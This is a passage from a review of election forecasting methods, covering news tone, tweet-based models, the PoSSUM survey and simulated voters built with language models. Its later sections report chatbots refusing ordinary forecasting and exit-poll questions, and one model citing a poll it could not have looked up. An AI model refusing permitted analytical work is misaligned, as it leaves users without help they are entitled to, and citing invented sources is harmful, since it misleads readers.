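This resembles the finding from election models that voters give more weight to the economy's recent direction than to its level. But it also means that much of the information in economic news is available from economic statistics. Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2018), in *Assessing the Relationship between Economic News Coverage and Mass Economic Attitudes*, measured how much by using 57 economic variables to predict the monthly tone of economic news from 1980 to 2014. The variables included prices, unemployment, jobs, incomes and share prices at several time lags. The tone measure came from Pablo Barberá and colleagues, who had trained a classifier on thousands of hand-coded articles from four national newspapers. The economic variables explained 68% of the variation in tone and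 85% of the variation in consumer sentiment, a survey measure of how people feel about the economy.

The researchers then took the part of each series that the statistics could not explain and checked whether the two leftovers moved together. They did. When leftover tone was one point more positive, leftover sentiment was about 0.19 points higher in the same month. Sentiment carries over from month to month, so the effect builds up to nearly one point over time:

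0.187 / (1 − (0.645 + 0.133 + 0.030)) ≈ 0.97.

The three numbers in brackets are the shares of sentiment that carry over from one, six and twelve months earlier. A typical swing in leftover tone, 2.5 points, is associated with a long-run change of about 2.5 points in sentiment. Boydstun and colleagues call this change large, though it is about a fifth of sentiment's normal variation of 13 points.

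Economic news therefore seems to add something to economic statistics, though it is less clear what. Newspapers may change how people see the economy, or they may pick up real conditions that official figures miss. In the second case, tone and sentiment could move together in the same month without either causing the other. A forecaster can use the signal either way, as long as the relationship holds.

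The 1992 election shows where news tone might help. Early official figures put economic growth from January to October of that year at 2.0%, later revised to 4.4%. Job growth was first estimated at 25,000 a month and later revised to 82,000. President George H. W. Bush complained that the press was too gloomy, and the revised data support him, but reporters and voters had only the early figures. A model fitted to revised statistics would overestimate how well voters thought the economy was doing in 1992. A model that used news tone would better reflect what voters had read.

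Tone can also mislead a model if its usual level shifts. Patterson reports that economic stories on CBS and NBC ran two to one negative from 2010 to 2016, although the economy had steadily improved since the financial crisis. A forecaster who used that ratio without adjusting it would have expected Obama to struggle in 2012, but he was re-elected. Economic news is negative in most periods, so only a departure from its normal level is informative, and the forecaster has to decide what that level is.

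*Do voters respond to the economy or to news reporting* examines votes rather than consumer sentiment, using 3 million articles from 15 developed countries. About 30% of the effect of economic growth on elections came through news sentiment, while unemployment affected votes directly. Reporting that departed from the real economy also correlated with election results, though less than people sometimes assume.

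These results concern fundamentals models, which are most useful months before the election. By the last week, polls already reflect how voters feel about the economy, whatever the reason. The best test would therefore start with a summer forecast built from polls, approval and economic statistics, add the part of economic news tone that those statistics don't explain, and check whether the error shrinks in elections not used to fit the model.

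## Can social-media posts or simulated voters improve on a poll?

News tone mostly reflects what reporters see in the polls. Social-media posts are more likely to contain something the polls miss, because they come from voters, including some who never answer pollsters. To simulate voters, a researcher describes invented people to a language model, asks how each would vote, and adds up thousands of answers like a poll. Because no real voters take part, any information about the current race has to come from the model's training text or the researcher's prompt.

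### Counting tweets

The idea of replacing polls with Twitter dates from about 2010. *Can LLMs Help Predict Elections?* (Gujral, Awaldhi and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, starting with a study of the 2009 German federal election, which reported that the number of tweets mentioning each party reflected its vote share about as well as polls did. Brendan O'Connor and colleagues then added sentiment and reproduced polls of consumer confidence and presidential approval from tweets. Other researchers tried similar methods on Dutch, French and US elections.

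Gayo-Avello (2013) objected that many of Twitter's claimed successes, including those involving opinion polls, were correlations between two series rather than predictions of events. An election is a single event, and a forecaster has to commit to a number before it happens. Someone who counts tweets after the result is known can choose whichever way of counting fits it, as with a tone index.

In *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, Huberty (2013) trained a model on the language of tweets about the 2010 congressional races. The model did better than a forecast based on incumbency on 2010 races left out of the training, but it failed in 2012, as did methods that used the number of tweets or their sentiment. One likely reason is that the words associated with winning change from one campaign to the next.

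The link between tweet sentiment and presidential approval has not held up well either. Pasek et al. (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President*, adjusted for the demographics of Twitter users and found that tweet sentiment and approval polls had similar long-term trends but very different short-term ones. A general-election campaign lasts a few months, so a forecaster would need the short-term trends to match.

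Language models can label the tweets better. Gujral and colleagues had two open models read 241,301 tweets about the 2022 state elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh and score each party in a tweet separately, which avoids confusing sentiment with stance. They tried five formulas for converting the scores into vote shares, got inconsistent answers, and averaged them. The average was closer to the results than opinion polls for most parties, but the models came out in 2023, after the elections, and the researchers did not have to choose their formulas before the results were known.

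### Letting the polls choose the words

The strongest case that posts add information comes from Beauchamp (2017), in *Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data*. Beauchamp combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign with more than 100 million political tweets from known states. Instead of deciding beforehand which words were good news for a candidate, Beauchamp let the polls decide. In outline, the model is

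poll result = *a* + *b*₁ × (frequency of word 1) + *b*₂ × (frequency of word 2) + … + error,

with one term for each of thousands of words. An ordinary regression with more words than polls could fit its own data perfectly and predict nothing. Beauchamp used a method that penalises large coefficients and selects a limited set of words, then tested the result on polls left out of the fitting.

*Want the most telling presidential polling data?*, a university news release (O'Connell, 2016), reports that the model followed the polls' rises and falls, could estimate the next day's polls before they came out, and called 22 of 24 states correctly. Such estimates would give early notice only if they were more accurate than assuming that the next day's polls will match the latest ones.

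Predicting the polls early does not necessarily improve a forecast of the vote. Beauchamp's model is trained to predict polls, so it picks up any bias they share. National polls understated Barack Obama by 3 points in 2012, and a model that matched them perfectly would have made the same error. Missing two states was also no improvement on the polls, since FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast called all 50 correctly that year. Tweets can still smooth out the noise in individual polls and fill in days and states that pollsters skip.

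The model worked especially well around the debates, when it detected a swing towards Mitt Romney and then away from him. Gelman and colleagues traced most of that swing to Democrats who had stopped answering polls, so the model reproduced a change that had mostly not happened among voters. It may have learned from the polls which words went with the swing, or discouraged Democrats may have posted less on Twitter too.

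### PoSSUM

PoSSUM, the method that Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch ran during the 2024 campaign, uses a language model to fill in a survey on behalf of real people who post on X, formerly Twitter. It does not learn from current polls. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) describes the first two polls, and *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) evaluates all five against the election result.

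Each poll started with a search for people who had posted in the previous week. Half the search covered posts that named a presidential candidate. The other half covered topics trending in the United States, because people who post about politics are not typical voters. GPT-4o then helped discard organisations, bots and people outside the country. It also estimated each remaining user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, and the program kept the user only if the sample was still short of people of that type.

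For each person who passed these checks, GPT-4o read the profile, the picture and the latest posts, then chose the person's most likely 2024 vote from a list. It had to write an explanation before choosing and rate how much of the answer was speculation. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answers, so Cerina asked about the vote in four ways and used the majority answer.

The last step was the kind of small-group weighting that Gelman and colleagues had applied to the Xbox survey. The group sizes came from Census Bureau data, extended with a large survey of how people had voted in 2020. The equation also included state results from 2020. A sample of about 1,050 people spread in proportion to population includes fewer than 20 from Wisconsin, so any estimate for a state that size has to rely heavily on the state's demographics and its last result.

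PoSSUM's early polls were close to those of other pollsters. They had Donald Trump ahead by 0.8 points in late August and Kamala Harris ahead by 0.8 in early September. The final PoSSUM poll, from 17 to 26 October, gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and called every state correctly except Nevada. The table compares it with conventional polls. The root-mean-square error in the last row is the square root of the average squared miss, so it counts large misses more heavily. The conventional polls' figure in that row is an approximation from the final state averages.

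| Error in margin, 2024 | PoSSUM's final poll | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| National lean to Harris | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Lean to Harris, seven swing states | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Root-mean-square error, seven swing states | about 3 | a little over 2 |

PoSSUM was less accurate than the national polls. In the swing states it leaned less than the polls, but its errors were more scattered and it ranked the states in the wrong order. In this one election, an equal mix of PoSSUM and the polls would have reduced the swing-state lean from 2.0 points to 1.6 but increased the national lean from 2.5 to 2.9.

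Cerina instead stresses how PoSSUM compared with individual pollsters. Its state errors were smaller than those of CNN, YouGov and the *New York Times*/Siena poll, and larger than those of AtlasIntel, Emerson and Morning Consult. This is impressive for a cheap poll that interviewed nobody. But a forecaster already has the average of all these firms, which is harder to beat.

PoSSUM's 50 correct calls in 51 contests don't show that it learned much about individual states from the posts. It estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020. Applying that shift to every state's 2020 margin would also have called 50 of 51, missing Michigan instead of Nevada. The national estimate is better evidence, because GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023, before either the campaign or the result. The actual shift was about 6 points, so PoSSUM got the direction right but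 less than half of the size.

The same caution applies to PoSSUM's results for groups of voters. It correctly estimated the direction of change since 2020 for the country as a whole and for 12 of 13 groups. However, nearly every group had moved towards Trump, so a guess that everyone had moved a little towards him would have scored the same. The sizes of the shifts are more revealing:

- PoSSUM had Black voters moving 8.7 points towards Trump, against 8.4 in other polls from the same dates.
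- It had Hispanic voters moving only 1.1 points, against 18.9.

Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labelled some conservative Hispanic users as white, because it relied on stereotypes to guess both ethnicity and vote. The error contributed to the misses in Nevada and Arizona. Conventional polls also overstated Hispanic support for Harris, but PoSSUM overstated it by more.

PoSSUM uses no polls directly, but old polling may have affected its estimates for minor candidates. It overstated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3. Kennedy had endorsed Trump in August 2024 but was still on the ballot in many states. One of Cerina's explanations is that GPT-4o's training data included polls from 2023, when minor candidates looked competitive, and that its estimates reflected those polls when a user's posts were uninformative. Another is that people who talk about minor candidates are more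 common on X than in the electorate.

Cerina also tested whether PoSSUM tracked changes in opinion during the campaign, but five polls of about 1,000 people each were too few to tell. The estimated chance that its national trend correlated positively with the polling average was 18%, though the figure for YouGov was also low, at 38%.

### Correcting tweets with the polls

The forerunners of PoSSUM relied on polls more openly. *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel*, dated 3 November 2020, used paid online workers to read tweets. It corrected its estimates for the skew of Twitter users using publicly available data, and judged them by how close they came to FiveThirtyEight's estimates. They were within 4 points on average, but FiveThirtyEight overstated Joe Biden's state margins by about 4 points.

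Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, later reanalyzed the 2020 tweets with GPT-3.5, giving it ten tweets from each of 4,459 users. Its estimates of the state margins had a root-mean-square error of 6 points, compared with 5 for FiveThirtyEight's. Cerina and Duch describe the two sets of estimates as on a par.

To correct for an excess of Biden supporters on Twitter, the method needs a rough estimate of how many there are in the country. Cerina and Duch took that number from FiveThirtyEight's national average, so the polls' national error carried over into their estimates. These overstated Biden's state margins by 5 points, compared with 4 points for FiveThirtyEight.

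The tweets did add some information about differences between states. Cerina and Duch measured how much of the state-to-state variation in the change since 2016 each method explained. A rule that moves every state by the same amount explains none. Their method explained 22% of the variation for the Democrats and 45% for the Republicans, but FiveThirtyEight explained about 60% for both. Cerina and Duch did not test whether combining the two methods would explain more.

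Cerina and Duch estimated that using GPT-3.5 instead of a human reader to label a sample of 1,000 users would put about 590 more of them in the group earning over $100,000 and add 183 college graduates. Weighting can correct a sample only if the labels are right. If the model labels most people rich, the weights exaggerate the influence of the few it labels poor.

### Simulated voters, step by step

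A poll of simulated voters uses no real respondents. Two studies led by Chenxiao Yu use a three-step method for this. Yu, Weng and colleagues (2024) developed it on past elections in *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning*, and Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) extended it to the 2024 race in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*.

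1. **Build the profiles.** The researchers used software that turns census totals for small areas into invented individuals, each with an age, sex, ethnicity, education, occupation, income, family and place of residence. The totals for the invented people match the real totals for each area.
2. **Ask for each vote.** The prompt tells the model to be that person in a given year and to choose the Democrat, the Republican or no preference.
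3. **Add up the answers.** In each state, the estimate is the number of Republican answers divided by the number of Republican and Democratic answers. Random sampling of profiles keeps the mix close to the state's population. With any other sample, the researcher would have to weight the answers.

For the third step, suppose 60% of a state's voters have no degree, and 55% of them vote Republican, compared with 40% of graduates. The Republican share is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49%. The 60% comes from the census, but the 55% and the 40% have to come from the language model, which learned them from text about earlier elections. If graduates in this state moved 5 points towards the Republican this year, the simulation would miss the shift unless the prompt implied it.

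A simulation can also look accurate in one state and miss another by several points because of the same error. Suppose the model exaggerates the education gap and has 70% of non-graduates and 20% of graduates voting Republican. In a state where 60% of voters have no degree, the total is 50%, which is almost right even though the estimates for both groups are badly wrong. In a state where 70% have no degree, the total is 55% when the true figure is 50.5%.

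Simulating many voters doesn't correct errors in the model. In their first study, Yu and colleagues used at least 4,269 profiles in each state and gave the margin of error as 1.5 points. Like a poll's margin of error, that covers only random sampling error, not the chance that the model is wrong about how people with those profiles vote.

### What the models already knew

Yu and colleagues tried three prompts. The first contained only the person's traits. The second added the parties' programmes and the candidates' biographies. For the third, they had the model place the person on a scale from liberal to conservative, then added that answer to the profile before asking for a vote.

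Yu and colleagues first tested the prompts on real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-4o's training data ran to 2023, so it covered both elections in the test. In the 2016 sample, 47.7% of respondents who chose a main candidate had voted for Trump, but the first prompt gave him 63%. In the 2020 sample, the figure was 41.2%, and the same prompt gave him 30%. Yu and colleagues noticed that the answers leaned towards each year's winner. A fixed political bias would have caused errors in the same direction both times, so the model's knowledge of the results seems to have influenced its answers.

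The two-step prompt did much better, at about 47% in both years. But for 2020 the researchers gave the model the ideology each respondent had stated in the survey interview, which is strong information about a person's vote.

The two-step prompt, run on invented profiles, picked the 2020 winner in 19 of 21 states, missing Arizona and North Carolina. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4o might have reproduced the outcome from its training text, so their second study used the 2024 election and models trained only on text from before that year. Shapeng Jiang, Lijia Wei and Chen Zhang also published simulations of the 2024 election. Yu and colleagues used ElectionSim, a system built by Xinnong Zhang and colleagues, as a comparison. The table gives the results for 11 competitive states in points of the Republican share of the two-party vote.

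| Model and prompt | Average miss | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, traits only | 21.4 | Democrat by 21.4 |
| GPT-4o, with campaign information | 26.0 | Democrat by 26.0 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | 3.5 | Democrat by 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two steps | 6.9 | Democrat by 5.4 |
| Qwen 72B, two steps | 10.7 | Democrat by 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two steps | 14.6 | Democrat by 14.6 |
| ElectionSim | 4.7 | Republican by 1.3 |

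The same prompt gave errors from 3.5 to 14.6 points depending on the model, and nobody had a good way to know before the election which model would be most accurate. Campaign information improved GPT-4o's state estimates for 2020 but made those for 2024 worse.

Even the best result is less accurate than the polls. An error of 3.5 points in one candidate's share means an error of about 7 points in the margin, while the typical battleground poll in 2024 missed the margin by 2.3 points. GPT-4o overstated Harris's share by 3 points and therefore her margin by about 6, three times as much as the polls overstated it.

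The previous election is a fairer comparison for a method that doesn't use polls. The simulation did worse than repeating each state's 2020 result, which would have missed the Republican share in these 11 states by 2 to 3 points, depending on how the states are weighted.

Yu and colleagues also found the exaggeration in the example above. Among men in 2020, the Republican lead was 2 points in a Pew Research Center study and 47.6 points among GPT-4o's simulated men. Ideology also predicted the simulated votes too well. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.44 for real survey respondents, 0.75 for GPT-4o's 2024 voters and 0.91 for its 2020 voters. Many real voters don't vote the way their ideology or demographic group would suggest, and election results often depend on how many of them there are in a given year. Changes in that number are hard to detect with a simulation in which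 nearly everyone votes as expected.

### New information and old information

These methods use the same kinds of inputs in different proportions. For each method, the table separates information gained during the campaign from information carried over from before it.

| Method | Learned during the campaign | Carried over from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp, 2012 | Words in tweets | Weights on the words, from that year's polls |
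| Cerina and Duch, 2020 | Users' posts | FiveThirtyEight's national average, past results, census data |
| PoSSUM, 2024 | Users' posts | 2020 results, census data, GPT-4o's reading up to October 2023 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | Party programmes and candidates' biographies | Census data and the models' training text |

Simulated voters are the least likely of these sources to add information to a poll. They are built from the parties' programmes, census data and a summary of how similar people voted before. Polls should already reflect the programmes, since voters know them, and a forecaster could get much of the rest from past results without a language model. Simulations might still help in a contest with no polls and no comparable past result, but a presidential race usually has both.

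The case for PoSSUM is stronger than the case for simulated voters, because it uses posts that people wrote during the campaign without having to agree to an interview. If voters who avoid pollsters post on X, PoSSUM could in principle detect part of the polls' nonresponse error. Its smaller lean in the swing states is consistent with that. But the Pew Research Center reported in 2021 that 70% of US social-media users rarely or never posted about political and social issues. For these users, GPT-4o has to guess from demographics, much as it does for simulated voters.

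Cerina raises the possibility that a simpler method, with demographic profiles and no posts, would have done as well in 2024. The direct test is to run the protocol twice on the same users, once with their posts and once with only their demographic labels, and compare both estimates with the polling average. If the two estimates agree, the posts add nothing. This test can no longer be done properly for 2024, because OpenAI has since changed GPT-4o without documenting how, and newer models may have the result in their training data. Even during the campaign, later versions of GPT-4o refused so many requests that Cerina kept using the May 2024 version. Both forms of the protocol would have to run side by side during a live campaign, with the estimates published before the vote.

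## What happens when a language model is asked for a candidate's chances?

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for one in a single sentence, whereas simulating voters requires inventing thousands of people. The model can answer with a win probability, a share of the vote or just a name. It may answer from its training text alone or first read news articles that a search tool retrieves.

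Most of the evidence from presidential races dates from 2024 and covers that year's models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Models have become much better forecasters since then, so the size of the 2024 errors is a poor guide to how a model would do in 2028. But some problems don't depend on a model's skill. The main one is separating what the model contributes from the polls it has read.

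### Asking for the vote in each state

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, made a forecast dated the day before the election. They prompted the model to act as an impartial prediction machine and give a candidate's share of the vote in one state as a whole number from 0 to 100. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number, so the researchers could record the probability of each share instead of only the share the model printed. They did this for both candidates in all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

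Comparing the two candidates' distributions gives each one's chance of winning a state. Suppose the model gives Harris 50% of the vote with probability 0.6 and 48% with probability 0.4, and gives Trump 49% for certain. Harris then has a 60% chance of winning the state. Combining the states gave Harris an average of 303 electoral votes to Trump's 235, and she won the election in 95% of cases. In the actual election, Trump won by 312 to 226, which gives the 95% forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

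Part of that overconfidence came from the calculation, which treats the states as independent although their polling errors are largely shared. If a candidate has a 70% chance in each of seven states and needs four of them, independent errors give an 87% chance of winning at least four, while a single error shared by all seven gives 70%. The calculation also treats the two candidates' vote shares as unrelated. In a two-way race, one candidate's share usually falls when the other's rises, so the margin is less certain than the calculation implies.

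For the 2020 election, the same method missed each candidate's share of a state's vote by less than half a point on average, in a year when the polls missed state margins by more than 4 points. The model had almost certainly learned the results from its training text. Bradshaw and colleagues also ran imaginary contests between five Republicans and five Democrats, set in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model consistently favoured the Democrats except when Trump was the Republican in 2016, which the researchers attributed to his real victory being in the training data. The lean appeared in swing states, where errors matter most to a presidential forecast, but not in safe ones.

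### Reading the news first

Retrieval deals with out-of-date training text by giving the model current articles. Pavlyshenko (2024), in *Using GPT Models for Qualitative and Quantitative News Analytics*, applied it to the 2024 campaign in three steps:

1. Google searches for both candidates' names found 436 web pages from five periods of about a fortnight, between 1 August and 15 October. One set of searches covered the whole web and the others covered eight news organisations, including the *New York Times*, Fox News and Reuters.
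2. GPT-4o read each page and returned positive and negative sentiment scores for each candidate, each candidate's probability of being elected, and the main themes.
3. A second prompt had GPT-4o summarise these results for each fortnight and for each news source.

The table gives the probabilities in the fortnightly summaries. The last column is the Brier score, given that Trump won.

| Pages from | Harris's probability | Main reasons in the summary | Brier score |
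|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 August | 0.505 | Broader appeal in key groups | 0.255 |
| 16–31 August | 0.52 | Moderate appeal, younger voters | 0.270 |
| 1–15 September | 0.525 | Endorsements, swing-state focus | 0.276 |
| 16–30 September | 0.50 | No clear front-runner | 0.250 |
| 1–15 October | 0.52 | Momentum in the polls, broader appeal | 0.270 |

Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the last forecast did slightly worse than a coin toss. That is no evidence against it, because it would have scored 0.23, slightly better than a coin toss, if Harris had won. Even if 0.52 had been exactly the right probability, forecasting it instead of 50% would have improved the expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004.

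Pavlyshenko wanted to produce material for political analysts, not to forecast the election, and notes that the method ignores the states and the Electoral College. Still, probabilities like these can't show that the model adds information to the polls. They barely move, so there is almost no variation to compare with changes in the race. The articles were also full of polls. The summaries mention tightly contested swing states and Harris leading in some polls, and anyone who had read that could have guessed a number close to 50%.

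The figure of 0.52 is also ambiguous, because it is equally plausible as a slightly leading candidate's win probability and as her share of the two-party vote. If it were a vote share, she would be 4 points ahead, and with a standard deviation of 4 points in the polls' errors, her chance of winning would be 84%. The output doesn't show which quantity GPT-4o produced.

The sentiment scores varied far more than the probabilities and differed between the candidates, while the average probabilities were nearly equal whichever source the pages came from. GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to have worked out a candidate's chances from the articles' tone. Its steady, near-even probabilities are what one would expect if it had taken them from reports of a close race.

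The dates may not be reliable. The summary for early August mentions Trump calling the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol a "day of love", which made news after he said it at a televised town hall on 16 October. The search tool's date filter probably let in later pages, so the August figure may be based partly on information from after August.

A better design would run the same model with and without the polls. Two weeks before the 2026 elections, Wheeler tried an informal version in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (2026). When told to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own forecasting model, all ten chatbots predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without that material, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep it. Democrats won the Senate, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026).

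Taking away the polls and markets cut the number of correct calls from ten to at most four. Wheeler's comparison measures how much the polls helped the chatbots. It can't show what the chatbots added to the polls, because a person reading the same polls would have made the same call. The chatbots' agreement, which Wheeler calls "one opinion in ten costumes", also doesn't count as ten pieces of evidence.

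### When the model declines to answer

Wheeler's ten chatbots all gave an answer, but in 2024 many models would not. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates or express political preferences. The paper argues that most developers have chosen "soft censorship", which discourages some kinds of answer without blocking them entirely. Companies applied their rules very differently. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle elections, found that Gemini gave an unrestricted answer to only 2% of election prompts, while ChatGPT answered most of them, sometimes wrongly.

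Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, collected the fullest record of what models would and wouldn't answer. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 versions, for more than 12,000 prompts. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they put most of these to 12 models nearly every day. Eight models had no internet access, three were copies of those models with Google Search attached, and one was a search-based model from Perplexity. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL.

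The questions included who would win, how each state would vote, and what share of the vote each candidate would get. Many models declined to predict the winner. Asked how men and women would split between Harris and Trump, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that nobody could accurately predict the percentages. It added that Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee, although her party had nominated her on 5 August. A refusal can therefore result from outdated training data as well as company policy.

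The team also asked the models which candidate was the most "competent", "honest" or "divisive", among other traits. They estimated that models avoided naming a candidate more than 40% of the time for every trait. GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus avoided it most, and Perplexity's model by far the least. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may find it harder to make a model refuse when it also draws on web pages they can't anticipate.

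### Inferring a forecast from exit-poll answers

Models that would not name a winner would often predict the answers to an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted. Cen and colleagues used these predictions to infer a forecast. They asked each model how voters as a whole would answer an exit-poll question, then how Harris, Trump and Biden voters would. All voters together are a mixture of these groups, apart from the few who choose someone else. If the model's figures are consistent, some mix of the groups reproduces its figure for all voters, and that mix is the model's implied forecast of the vote.

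With two candidates, let *h* be the percentage of Harris voters who give a certain answer, *t* the percentage of Trump voters and *a* the percentage of all voters. If Trump's share of the vote is *w*, then

*a* = *w* × *t* + (1 − *w*) × *h*, so *w* = (*h* − *a*) / (*h* − *t*).

The table uses invented figures for a question from the study, whether life for the next generation will be better or worse than today.

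| Answer | Harris voters | Trump voters | All voters, first case | All voters, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 40% | 20% | 28% | 15% |
| Worse | 30% | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| About the same | 30% | 20% | 24% | 25% |

In the first case, the answer "better" implies that Trump's share is (40 − 28) / (40 − 20), or 60%. The other two answers also give 60%, so the model has in effect forecast a Trump landslide without naming a winner.

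The second case has no solution because an average of 40% and 20% can't be as low as 15%. The formula gives Trump 125% of the vote, compared with 100% using the figures for "worse" and 50% using those for "about the same". GPT-4o's real predictions had the same fault, since its figure for all voters expecting a better life was lower than its figures for Harris, Trump and Biden voters.

The columns of a real exit poll can't contradict each other this way, because they all come from the same interviews. A language model produces each column separately and may draw on different material for each. Its figure for all voters might come from general surveys about the country's future, for example, while its figure for Trump voters comes from articles about his rallies.

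Cen and colleagues handled such cases by looking for non-negative weights that added up to 100%, and they dropped questions for which their program found no solution. Even with these limits, the closest permissible mix can be absurd, as in the second case, where it is 100% Trump voters.

The method is also unreliable when the groups give similar answers. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of Harris voters and 8% of Trump voters are voting for the first time. If its figure for all voters is 9%, the implied vote is an even split. If the figure is 8.5%, Trump's implied share is 75%, so rounding by half a point can move the forecast by 25 points. Including Biden makes this worse, because a model is likely to predict much the same answers for his voters as for Harris's, which leaves little basis for dividing the weight between them. The team kept him because he was still a candidate when they designed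 the study, and some of the models could not have contained information about his withdrawal.

The winner implied by GPT-4o's figures depended on the subject of the question. The figures implied more Trump voters when the question was about how well the federal government was working or people's opinion of Harris, and more Harris and Biden voters when it was about education, immigration or climate change. With Biden left out, the figures generally favored Harris on questions about issues, and Trump on questions about the candidates, the government and the next generation. A forecaster could therefore get either winner by choosing the questions, and an average over all of them would depend on how many of each kind were on the list.

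### Answers that change without any news

Asking a model the same question every day should show whether its forecast follows the campaign. To compare the answers, Cen and colleagues converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question. They set random variation to zero for the models without internet access, so those models' answers should have changed only if the models did.

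The answers varied from day to day and sometimes shifted abruptly. GPT-4o's answers shifted around 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the May version with an August one. A forecaster tracking its daily answers could have mistaken that shift for a reaction to the campaign. PoSSUM avoided this by keeping the May version.

The team found no clear cause for the other two shifts. Several Claude and GPT models shifted on 3 September, and another shift followed on 24 September. It would be odd for two rival companies to update their models on the same day, and the team was using fixed, dated versions of at least two of the Claude models. The team also switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, so a change in the study's own software may have caused that day's shift.

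These shifts were mostly in wording, and the measure doesn't show whether a forecast moved. Some shifts did change how much a model speculated. On 24 September Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to say how people with different incomes would vote. The next day it still declined to give figures, but added that poorer voters might lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

Every model also changed its answers somewhat when the prompt began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most and GPT-4's generally least, though GPT-4o was the most sensitive to the user's party. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can alter a model's vote distributions. As with polls, averaging over many versions of a question reduces noise but does not reduce a bias that all the versions share.

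Internet access made some answers follow the polls. In mid-September, Gemini with search sometimes reported that voters trusted Harris more on the economy and sometimes that polls were split. Without search, the same model cited "a recent poll" that had an unnamed Democratic candidate ahead on the economy by 40% to 35%. It couldn't look up a recent poll, so an answer that cites a poll doesn't prove that the model looked one up.

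### Predicted popularity against real polls

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, checked part of the same dataset against real surveys. They took predictions of how many voters would have a favourable opinion of Harris and of Trump from nine configurations, meaning models with or without search, and compared them with five polls drawn at random from an archive. The polls came from Ipsos, ABC News, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN, and ran from late July to late October. Favourability is closely related to voting, though people sometimes vote for a candidate they dislike, and most of the models would give a number for it.

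All nine configurations overstated Harris's favourability on average over the period. The median configuration put it at about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%, although the polls showed a nearly even split between favourable and unfavourable opinions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, was among the closest to the polls. Polling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large, since national polls of the vote overstated Harris's margin by 2.5 points.

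The errors for Trump were smaller and in both directions. The models' estimates were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls and above the other three. The largest gap, 10 to 15 points, was with the ABC poll. The models' averages for Trump were within about 10 points of one another, while those for Harris were much further apart.

Web search did not correct the errors. Models with search changed their answers more often, but their predictions for Harris were still too high, and they were no more accurate overall than models without it. This isn't a strong test of retrieval, because Cen and colleagues limited the length of answers to save money, and many of the search-equipped models ran out of space before they finished answering.

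As with a headline index, a constant error would do little harm to a forecast, but a model's answers must move with opinion to be useful. Many of the models repeated the same figure for Harris for days at a time, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the study, so that figure couldn't add anything to a changing polling average.

### How refusals bias the sample

Parikh and colleagues could only use models that gave percentages in a readable form. They had to exclude GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro without search from the analyses of both Harris and Trump. They also excluded Claude 3 Haiku from the analysis of Harris because it replied that it would not speculate on hypothetical exit polls, although it gave percentages for Trump.

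Refusals bias the results if the models that refuse would have given different answers from the rest. Suppose six of ten models would put a candidate's favourability at 60% and the other four would put it at 48%, for an average of about 55%. If those four are cautious models that decline to answer, the average becomes 60%. A reader would see six models in perfect agreement and might take that as a sign of accuracy.

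The researchers suspect that models willing to give confident numbers may also be the overconfident ones. If so, the average error across all 12 models would be smaller than the published figure, though nobody can check this without the missing answers. The same problem arises when a single model answers only on some days or about some candidates. A forecaster who drops the refusals then compares different sets of questions, and one who counts a refusal as 50% invents a forecast the model didn't give.

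### Why were the predictions too favourable to Harris?

Parikh and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be partly right. The models' training text may over-represent news organisations and online communities that liked Harris more than the electorate did. She also had far less coverage than Trump, who had been at the centre of national politics for about a decade. The models may therefore have had to extrapolate, which would also explain why their answers about her differed more.

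However, a lack of coverage doesn't explain why the errors were all in her favour. Before she became the candidate, polls generally found more people unfavourable to her than favourable, so a model repeating old polls would have underestimated her favourability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something like this on 23 September, when it predicted 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable and described that as a slight improvement on current polls. A lack of coverage also doesn't explain why the model that Bradshaw and colleagues used favoured Democrats in most of their imaginary contests.

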